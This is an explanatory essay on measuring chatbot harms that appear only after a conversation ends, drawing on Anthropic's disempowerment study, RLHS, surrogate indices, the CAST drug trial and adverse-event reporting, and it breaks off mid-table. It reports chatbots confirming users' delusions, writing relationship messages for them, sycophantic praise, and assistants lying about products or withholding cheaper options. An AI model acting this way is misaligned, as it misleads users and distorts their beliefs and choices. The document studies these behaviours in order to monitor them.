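A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values or what they do after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. They took 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and processed them in three steps:

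1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude.
3. Models summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

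For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, while confirming a delusion would count as severe. Anthropic published the resulting rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

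Each severe rate is below one in 1,000, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In the reality-distortion cases, users usually brought a suspicion or theory and asked whether it was right, and Claude emphatically agreed. Claude rarely invented the false belief itself. In some severe cases, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that users' families or the government were persecuting them. In the action-distortion cases, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

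*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found similar behaviour in conversations where a user's false beliefs had grown with a chatbot's encouragement. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. The logs came from people who had been through such spirals, so the percentage can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

### How far to trust the classifier

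Automated classification works as a monitor because it applies a different standard from the user's, so it can flag a conversation that the user enjoyed. It can also cover far more conversations than people could read, but its mistakes matter a great deal when the harm is rare.

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5 with a human labeller on 50 conversations, each with seven ratings. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, which is reasonable agreement on a subjective question. However, the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many severe cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

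Even a low false-alarm rate could inflate the figures for severe cases. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 conversations in the whole sample. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would make up nearly half of the 1,140. A sample of 50 is far too small to rule that out.

Other mistakes lower the count. In a separate check, the first screening step discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. The classifier, Opus 4.5, may also miss the same problems the chatbot does. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if Opus 4.5 learned the same falsehoods in training, it will not flag Sonnet 4.5 for repeating them.

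Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as precise. Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the absolute rates, because errors would have to differ greatly between topics to produce a gap as wide as the one between relationship advice and software.

### How users rated the flagged conversations

To find out whether users object to such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the approval rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, though the paper plots these rates without printing their values. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it does not come merely from people rating personal chats more generously.

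Timing could still explain part of the difference. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose flagged conversations made up 2% of ratings in the first month and 6% in the last, and users approved of them at the same rate as other conversations in each month. Across the two months, flagged conversations would have an approval rate of 81.7%, against 79.7% for all conversations, only because a larger share of them came from the month with higher approval.

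The study compares flagged conversations with a single average for the whole period, so it cannot separate this effect from a real preference. But no month's overall approval exceeded 83.7%, and the flagged conversations scored above 79.8%, so if users did mark them down, they did so by less than four points on average.

Thumbs ratings therefore do little or nothing to train a model to avoid these conversations. They may also reward the harm, as Bing's query and revenue figures did, but this is less certain.

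### When users regret what they did

Some transcripts contain signs that potential distortion became actual. A user may report having acted on a false belief, or return to complain about what happened after sending a message that Claude wrote. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

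Among the rated conversations, approval was well below average in those with signs of actual action distortion. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. Approval was also low for actual value judgement distortion, but that result deserves less weight because the researchers could not find any confirmed examples to test the classifier on.

However, conversations with signs of actual reality distortion had above-average approval. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had confirmed, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. Users can only report a harm with a thumbs-down once they recognise it, and someone with a false belief has no reason to think the conversation went badly.

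### Would a preference model penalise such replies?

Companies rarely train a chatbot on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which learns from human judgements to predict which reply people would favour. It can also learn to give higher scores to honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would discourage disempowering replies.

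The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 possible answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. If the model penalised disempowering replies, their share among the selected answers should have fallen as the sets grew, but it barely changed. Tests with two artificial judges, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them, showed that the share could have fallen or risen substantially.

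The thumbs ratings suggest that users strongly preferred such replies. This preference model did not score them much higher, but it did not correct for the users' preference either. The classifier that sorted the replies was also noisy, sometimes labeling replies differently when they had no apparent difference, which could hide a small effect.

The paper's examples raise a more basic question about what should count as disempowering. In one, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks Claude to just decide what to do next. One reply orders the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but says that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The classifier counted the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher, at 0.838 compared with −0.139 for the second,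 and many people would prefer it too.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a traveller who uses GPS loses little by never learning to navigate by the stars. The above-average ratings could reflect what they call "a robust human desire to defer".

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online posts about ChatGPT. Some users defended even plain validation, crediting ChatGPT's support with real improvements in their mental health. Others said its validation had encouraged them to cut people off, and some lost faith in their own work when they realised its praise had been empty.

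Deferring to Claude was reasonable if the person would still approve of it with accurate information. Someone who lets Claude plan an afternoon probably would, but someone who ends a marriage because Claude diagnosed their spouse as a narcissist from one side of the story might not. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these cases. The classifier can take the stakes into account, but its assessment still relies on a guess about what the person values.

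The harm from agreeing with users is easier to measure when questions have right answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four chatbot personas by pushing back on their answers. The persona designed to be objective finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary chatbot and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one.

### Why flagged conversations became more common

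The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most noticeably after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise took several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly.

Personal subjects became more common among the rated conversations, but that does not fully explain the rise in flagged conversations either, because the flagged share also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have submitted fewer ratings to complain about them, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of the total. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

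Anthropic reports that sycophancy was declining from one generation of Claude to the next. If so, a test of the model's replies would have shown improvement while the rated conversations appeared to be getting worse. The two can differ because a conversation also depends on who the user is and what they ask about.

### Later evidence

Sharma and colleagues published their classifier instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots. The closest follow-up is from the same company, Anthropic, and measures sycophancy rather than disempowerment. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when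 the user had pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% when they had not.

These results support the earlier finding that the problem is concentrated in personal subjects, but they do not independently confirm it, because both studies used Claude models to judge conversations with Claude. Anthropic then used the patterns it found to write training scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in difficult relationship conversations. Many other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not be the reason.

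Transcripts don't show what happens to users after a chat, so some researchers have followed the users themselves. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used it more. In either case, a company that measures success by how often people use its chatbot would count these users' heavy use as a success.

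*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but the researchers found no increase in intellectual humility or connection to real-world relationships, benefits that support from other people typically brings. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being.

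*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the result could still be too high or too low if the people who dropped out fared differently in ways the adjustment did not capture.

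## What can delayed outcomes reveal?

Anthropic's classifier judged conversations from their transcripts, but many harms appear only after a conversation ends. To find these harms, a company needs to know a later outcome, such as a student's mark in an exam taken without help, or a patient's health two months after following advice. The company can wait for the outcome, simulate it, or predict it from something it can measure sooner. Waiting gives the most direct evidence, but more people come to harm in the meantime. Simulation and prediction are faster, but either can miss the harm the company is looking for.

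### The cost of waiting

While a company waits, its system keeps running:

harmful sessions before the first outcome = sessions per day × harm rate × delay in days

Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions a day, one in 1,000 does harm, and the harm takes 60 days to show. By the time the company sees the first harm, there have been 60,000 harmful sessions (1,000 a day for 60 days). Withdrawing the chatbot on day 60 doesn't undo them, and their effects keep appearing for another 60 days.

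If the new version handles only 1% of sessions, the same wait leads to 600 harmful sessions, but the company also gets less evidence. Suppose 1% of users would have had the bad outcome anyway, so the new version raises the rate to 1.1%. The first day's 10,000 sessions then lead to about 110 bad outcomes instead of 100, which could easily be chance. The company needs about 80,000 sessions, or eight days of the trial release, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it then stops the trial and waits for the outcomes, only about 80 sessions do harm. This assumes that the company knows the 1% baseline rate, which it could get from a control group.

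### Attributing an outcome to an update

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts agreed that platforms care about long-term business results but cannot run most experiments long enough to observe them. A typical experiment at these platforms lasts three days to three months.

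Suppose the chatbot company releases an update every 14 days. The first outcomes for version 1 arrive on day 60, when version 5 is already in use. If a daily user then fails an exam, that person has used all five versions, and any of them could be the cause. Recording which version handled each session helps if a single session caused the harm and the delay is always the same. If the delay varies between 30 and 60 days, the harms that appear on any one day come from three or four versions.

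Sigerson and colleagues describe the late outcome as a function of the whole sequence of versions, Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_t), where Z_t is the version in use at time t. Comparing people who received every update with people who received none measures the effect of the sequence, but it doesn't show which update caused the effect, or whether two updates did harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Five updates have five separate effects and ten possible interactions between pairs. Sigerson and colleagues list separating these effects as an unsolved problem, and add that a system that learns from new data can change even when nobody updates it.

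### Do late results contradict early ones?

The workshop's experts thought it rare for an effect to change direction over time. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality criteria for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users.

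Measuring an outcome later helps only if the later measurement detects something that the early one missed. Systematic public evidence on delayed outcomes is scarce. Platforms run long experiments mainly on their biggest changes, and mostly measure activity, retention and revenue. These measures can miss harm, since someone who has come to believe a falsehood that a chatbot confirmed may keep using the chatbot for years. The ratings of Claude suggest that such users often approve of these conversations, so asking them to rate the conversations again a year later might not reveal the harm either.

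### Simulating what happens next

Training needs many thousands of ratings, and companies can't wait months for each one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a reply. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It distinguishes two estimates of how useful a conversation was:

- **Foresight value** is the utility that the user expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation.
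- **Hindsight value** is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, given what the user then does.

Suppose no television in a shop has the feature a customer needs. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If the assistant lies, the customer buys a television, expecting a utility of 1, but gets −1. The lie therefore scores one point higher than honesty if the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, but one point lower if the customer does so after delivery.

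The assistant's statements can change what the customer believes, but they can't directly influence a simulator that has no access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors therefore give the assistant no incentive to mislead people.

They tested the method in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. To produce one training example:

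1. The simulated customer, who needs a particular feature, talks to the assistants of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The simulator reveals whether the chosen product has the feature.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. The researchers trained on 10,000 such comparisons to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. They measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

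The table shows results for a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the customer rated the service | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The smaller simulator was less accurate, but using it kept most of the improvement. The same pattern appeared when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses. Training in the shop also affected other tasks. On a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after ordinary RLHF, but was 58% after RLHS.

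### The human study

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with a trained assistant, randomly assigning each person to a version trained on immediate ratings or one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
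|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same initial ratings. A company that relied on those ratings alone would have slightly preferred the assistant that left most of its customers with regrets.

The delay in this study was short, and nobody spent their own money. The researchers also knew exactly which outcome to reveal because they had told participants which feature to want. In a separate check, the simulated customer chose between two shops in ten scenarios and always picked the same shop as most people. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten choices about once in nine attempts.

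Advice can have consequences for months or years. Liang and colleagues prove that as a simulation gets longer, evaluators' choices approach those of someone who sees everything that follows. Their proof weights each step γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. After N steps, the unseen future can change total utility by at most γ^(N+1) of its full range, so a short simulation is enough only if later harm counts for very little. If each step is one day, what happens after a 60-day simulation can change utility by up to 0.2% of the range when γ is 0.9, but by up to 54% when γ is 0.99.

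### When the simulator omits the same harm

The proof also assumes that the simulation contains every effect that matters within those N steps. If a chatbot wrongly treats two medicines as safe together, a simulator built from the same model will probably predict that the patient stays well, and the evaluator will then rate the bad advice highly even in hindsight. Training can therefore favour advice whose harm the simulator fails to predict, even if the chatbot does nothing to persuade the simulator that the advice is safe.

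A simulator that misses most harms can still lead to the right choice. In the earlier example, version B of a chatbot earned 50 more good ratings than version A per 1,000 chats, but caused 40 more harms, each worth −10. If a simulator reveals the same share q of each version's harms, the company prefers A when 400q is greater than 50, so the simulator needs to reveal only slightly more than one harm in eight.

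But the simulator may not reveal the same share of harms for both. If it reveals half of A's 20 harms and a tenth of B's 60, the company sees ten harms from A and six from B, and chooses B. Training makes this more likely, because it discourages replies whose harm the simulator reveals but not those whose harm it misses.

Liang and colleagues found a small example of an omission that hindsight feedback missed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B had them and cost $950 and $770, while the description of option C didn't say. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that C had adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight said that A was the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. The simulator would have confirmed that A had adjustable racks, but it revealed nothing about B, the cheaper dishwasher the customer had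 missed. In this case, training had removed the lie about the required feature but not the incentive to withhold information about other products. A simulation that reveals every product's features would expose this omission, but its designers need to know which facts to include.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that people use to predict a later one, as when doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data:

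| | Who received the new system | Early measurements | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Other records | Unknown | Known | Known |

The other records show how the early measurements S and people's background characteristics X relate to the late outcome Y. The surrogate index is the average late outcome for people with given values of both:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

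An analyst calculates this index for everyone in the new experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the average difference in the index between people with and without the new system.

Suppose a school tests an AI tutor and wants to predict its effect on exam marks at the end of the year. In past records, an extra point on homework goes with 0.3 extra points in the exam, and an extra point on a quiz taken without help goes with 0.6. After two weeks, the tutor has raised homework marks by 10 points and lowered quiz marks by 2. The predicted effect on the exam is

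0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = +1.8 points

The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the students with and without the tutor are otherwise comparable, as random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the tutor affects exam marks only through homework and quiz marks. More precisely, among students with the same early marks and background, knowing who had the tutor doesn't help to predict the exam result.
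- **Comparability:** early marks and exam results have the same relationship in the past records as in the new experiment.

Suppose the tutor also makes students give up sooner on hard problems, which lowers their exam scores by 5 points without affecting their early marks. The true effect is 1.8 − 5 = −3.2 points, but the prediction remains +1.8. Testing more students would only make the wrong prediction more precise. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often have narrow confidence intervals, which do not account for this kind of error.

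With only these two datasets, nobody can test whether the three assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy might fail and the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any effect, however harmful. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the system affects the outcome through other paths. If comparability holds, the error is no larger than that limit. The school could be sure that its tutor helps only if other paths changed exam marks by less than 1.8 points, and it can hardly judge that for a harm it hasn't thought of.

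More early measurements make surrogacy more plausible. If the school also tested how long students persist with a hard problem, a drop in persistence could lower the prediction. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that attracts clicks but no interest in the product. Counting only clicks would make the advertisement look successful. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

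### How well prediction can work

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. The programme had randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to training or a control group, and the researchers had nine years of employment data on them. They hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them using records from three other places. The training had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

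| Early data used | Average effect so far | Predicted nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Because the benefit faded, simply extrapolating from the first 18 months would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect. The surrogate index came close to the true effect using the same 18 months of data.

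Athey and colleagues also used the hidden results to test surrogacy. After they adjusted for the first three months of data, the training still made a difference of 5.2 points to long-term employment, so three months were not enough. After they adjusted for 18 months, the remaining difference was only 0.4 points. Comparability failed its test at 18 months, but by only about 1 point. But without the surrogacy assumption, 18 months of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

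Online services have also had good results predicting long-term effects from early data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict results at 63 days. Conclusions based on the predictions matched those based on the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified at most 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. Agreement can be high even for a poor method when most changes have little effect. If 90 out of 100 changes had no clear effect, a method that always predicted no effect would be right 90% of the time.

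Netflix was also predicting a later value of something it already measured, which is easier than predicting a different kind of harm. In drug trials, the surrogate is often quite different from the late outcome, as when a blood test is used to predict survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) reports that the most famous failure of a surrogate outcome led to thousands of deaths. After a heart attack, damaged muscle can cause extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. Doctors therefore had good reason to hope that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. US regulators approved one such drug, flecainide, in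 1985.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and enrolled 2,309 patients. All the patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first checked that a drug could suppress a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore succeeded on the surrogate outcome, fewer extra beats, before the comparison began.

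In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals for these two drugs, after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

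The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A second trial continued to test moricizine but ended early in 1992 after patients taking it died at a higher rate, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

The extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would have been useless but not harmful. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs must have caused about 37 deaths in some other way. If suppressing the extra beats saved five patients, the drugs caused about 42 deaths. This kind of direct harm violates surrogacy, just as lost persistence did in the tutor example.

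Doctors would have struggled to detect the harm without a placebo group. The patients were already seriously ill, so doctors could have attributed each death to heart disease. Monitoring the extra beats more closely would not have helped, because the drugs did suppress them.

Late outcomes in one group are also limited evidence about other groups. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths in CAST to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply. It argues that guidelines wrongly extended the trial's warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes the same criticism. A chatbot company faces a similar problem if it measures late outcomes among adults and then releases the product to children.

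### Can statistics detect a failing surrogate?

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like CAST, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the late outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

1. People with better surrogate values tend to have better late outcomes.
2. The treatment does not make the surrogate worse at any level.
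3. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do better than those who did not.

The third condition is easier to meet than surrogacy in one respect, because it lets a treatment help through other paths. But a harm like the one in CAST would still violate it.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that researchers can check such conditions only in a study that measured the late outcome. Researchers already know from that study whether the treatment did harm, but they still need to know whether it will do harm in a new study, where the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome may differ.

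Hsiao and Parast use several earlier studies to estimate the probability of a surrogate paradox in a new study. They fit the relationship between the surrogate and the late outcome, separately for people with and without the treatment, and estimate how much it varies between studies. They then generate hundreds of plausible relationships for the new study and apply them to its surrogate measurements. The estimated probability is the share of these relationships that imply a harmful effect. In simulations, the estimate was usually close to the true probability, for example 3.4% when the true value was 2.9%.

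The method did less well on real data. The researchers used trials of two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and a short questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. For one psychiatrist, the new drug looked better on the short questionnaire but worse on the long one. The method put the probability of such a paradox at 15% for this case and 2% for a case without one. The standard errors were over 30 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence that the method can tell such cases apart. The apparent paradox may also have been due to chance, since the group of patients was small.

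The method uses variation among the earlier studies to estimate how far the relationship might shift, so it has no information about a new kind of harm that only the newest system causes. A treatment can also help on average while harming some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes methods that bound how many people could be harmed in this way. It also proposes checking whether a surrogate stays aligned with individual effects across a chosen range of conditions.

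Confounding can also make surrogates unreliable. People with more free time may use a service more now and next year, so early use predicts later use even if increasing early use wouldn't increase later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, under such confounding, a change could raise short-term engagement and reduce long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also develops a method for handling unobserved confounding.

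Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from past experiments instead of ordinary records, because random assignment removes this confounding. Few platforms have enough long experiments for this, but a platform can use even a few to check a surrogate's predictions. These experiments are not a fair sample, because companies usually stop a change early if it looks obviously bad. They therefore have more long-term evidence about changes that looked good at first than about changes that looked harmful.

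## What can indirect signals reveal?

Companies never learn about some of the late outcomes their systems cause. If a chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe together and a user falls ill, the hospital has no reason to tell the company. But the user's family may ring a poison helpline, and the helpline counts its calls. That count is an indirect signal, a measurement of something that harm affects, used when nobody measures the harm itself.

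An indirect signal is useful only if harm moves it by more than its normal variation. Suppose the bad advice leads to 60 extra calls a month. If the helpline usually gets 10,000 calls a month, chance shifts the total by about 100 either way, which would hide the extra 60. But if it usually gets 100 calls about that pair of medicines, chance shifts that number by only about 10, and 60 more would be obvious.

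The company also has to keep the signal out of training. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but training had already rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so good results were weak evidence.

Finally, the signal's errors should differ from the main signal's. If ratings reveal 10% of harms, helpline calls reveal 30%, and their errors are independent, the two together reveal 37%. If everyone who rates a harmful chat down also calls the helpline, they reveal only 30%. Residents' crime reports help correct patrol data because residents see places where no officer goes. Similarly, a conversation classifier can flag harmful chats that users enjoyed.

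### Complaints and disproportionality

Drug regulators have long used complaints as a signal. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, and analysts look for drugs that account for an unusual share of the reports of a particular side effect. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure for this using Britain's Yellow Card database. The European Medicines Agency originally used the measure to screen its own database.

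The calculation works for any product that people complain about:

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The harm appears in 3% of reports on the first product and 0.5% of reports on the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is

(30/1,000) ÷ (50/10,000) = 6

If the product were like the others, about 5 of its 1,000 reports would mention the harm. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 30.

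Evans and colleagues tried the measure on 15 newly marketed drugs. They counted a signal when there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and a standard test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. Of the 481 signals, 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

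A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, compares reports that name the harm with reports that don't. In this example it is (30 × 9,950) ÷ (970 × 50) = 6.2. The European regulator later switched to this ratio. Rothman and colleagues argue in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* that it can estimate relative risk, and that using it makes analysts think about which reports belong in the comparison. But *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such measures cannot estimate risk and do not necessarily indicate a cause. They only identify combinations that people report more often than expected.

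The caution is justified, because the ratio can change while the product does exactly as much harm as before:

| What changes | Reports on the product that name the harm | Reports on others that name it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 1,000 | 50 of 10,000 | 6 |
| The product's users report every problem twice as often | 60 of 2,000 | 50 of 10,000 | 6 |
| News coverage doubles reports of this harm alone | 60 of 1,030 | 50 of 10,000 | 11.7 |
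| The company fixes a billing fault, which ends 500 other complaints | 30 of 500 | 50 of 10,000 | 12 |
| The other products begin to cause the harm just as often | 30 of 1,000 | 300 of 10,000 | 1 |

The method's main strength, shown in the second row, is that the ratio cancels out the effect of some products having users who complain more about everything. The last row is the most worrying for AI. If every chatbot flatters its users to a similar degree, none will have an unusual share of complaints about flattery.

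### Under-reporting and missing denominators

People report only a small share of side effects. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. One Australian hospital, however, reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

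Because reporting rates vary so widely, a count of reports is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Thirty reports would mean about 42 cases at the Australian hospital's rate, 500 at the review's median and 750 at the Canadian rate.

Estimating a product's risk requires knowing how many people used it, even when the count of cases is accurate. Five hundred cases is 5% of 10,000 users but 0.005% of 10 million. A complaints database doesn't record users who had no complaint, so it can't provide the total number of users.

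In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) estimated how many reactions to two eye treatments go unreported. They divided the number of reported reactions by the number of daily doses sold, then compared the result with the rate per daily dose in a study that actively looked for reactions. A chatbot company could do something similar because it knows how many sessions it handles, but an outside regulator usually doesn't have that number.

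A denominator also makes trends easier to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions therefore cannot explain most of the rise, but doctors may have become more willing to report reactions. The paper also mentions documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

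### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Complaints depend on somebody choosing to complain, so some governments require AI developers to report serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union required this for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since added a reporting requirement through SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois are about to take effect.

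| Duty | Deadline for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
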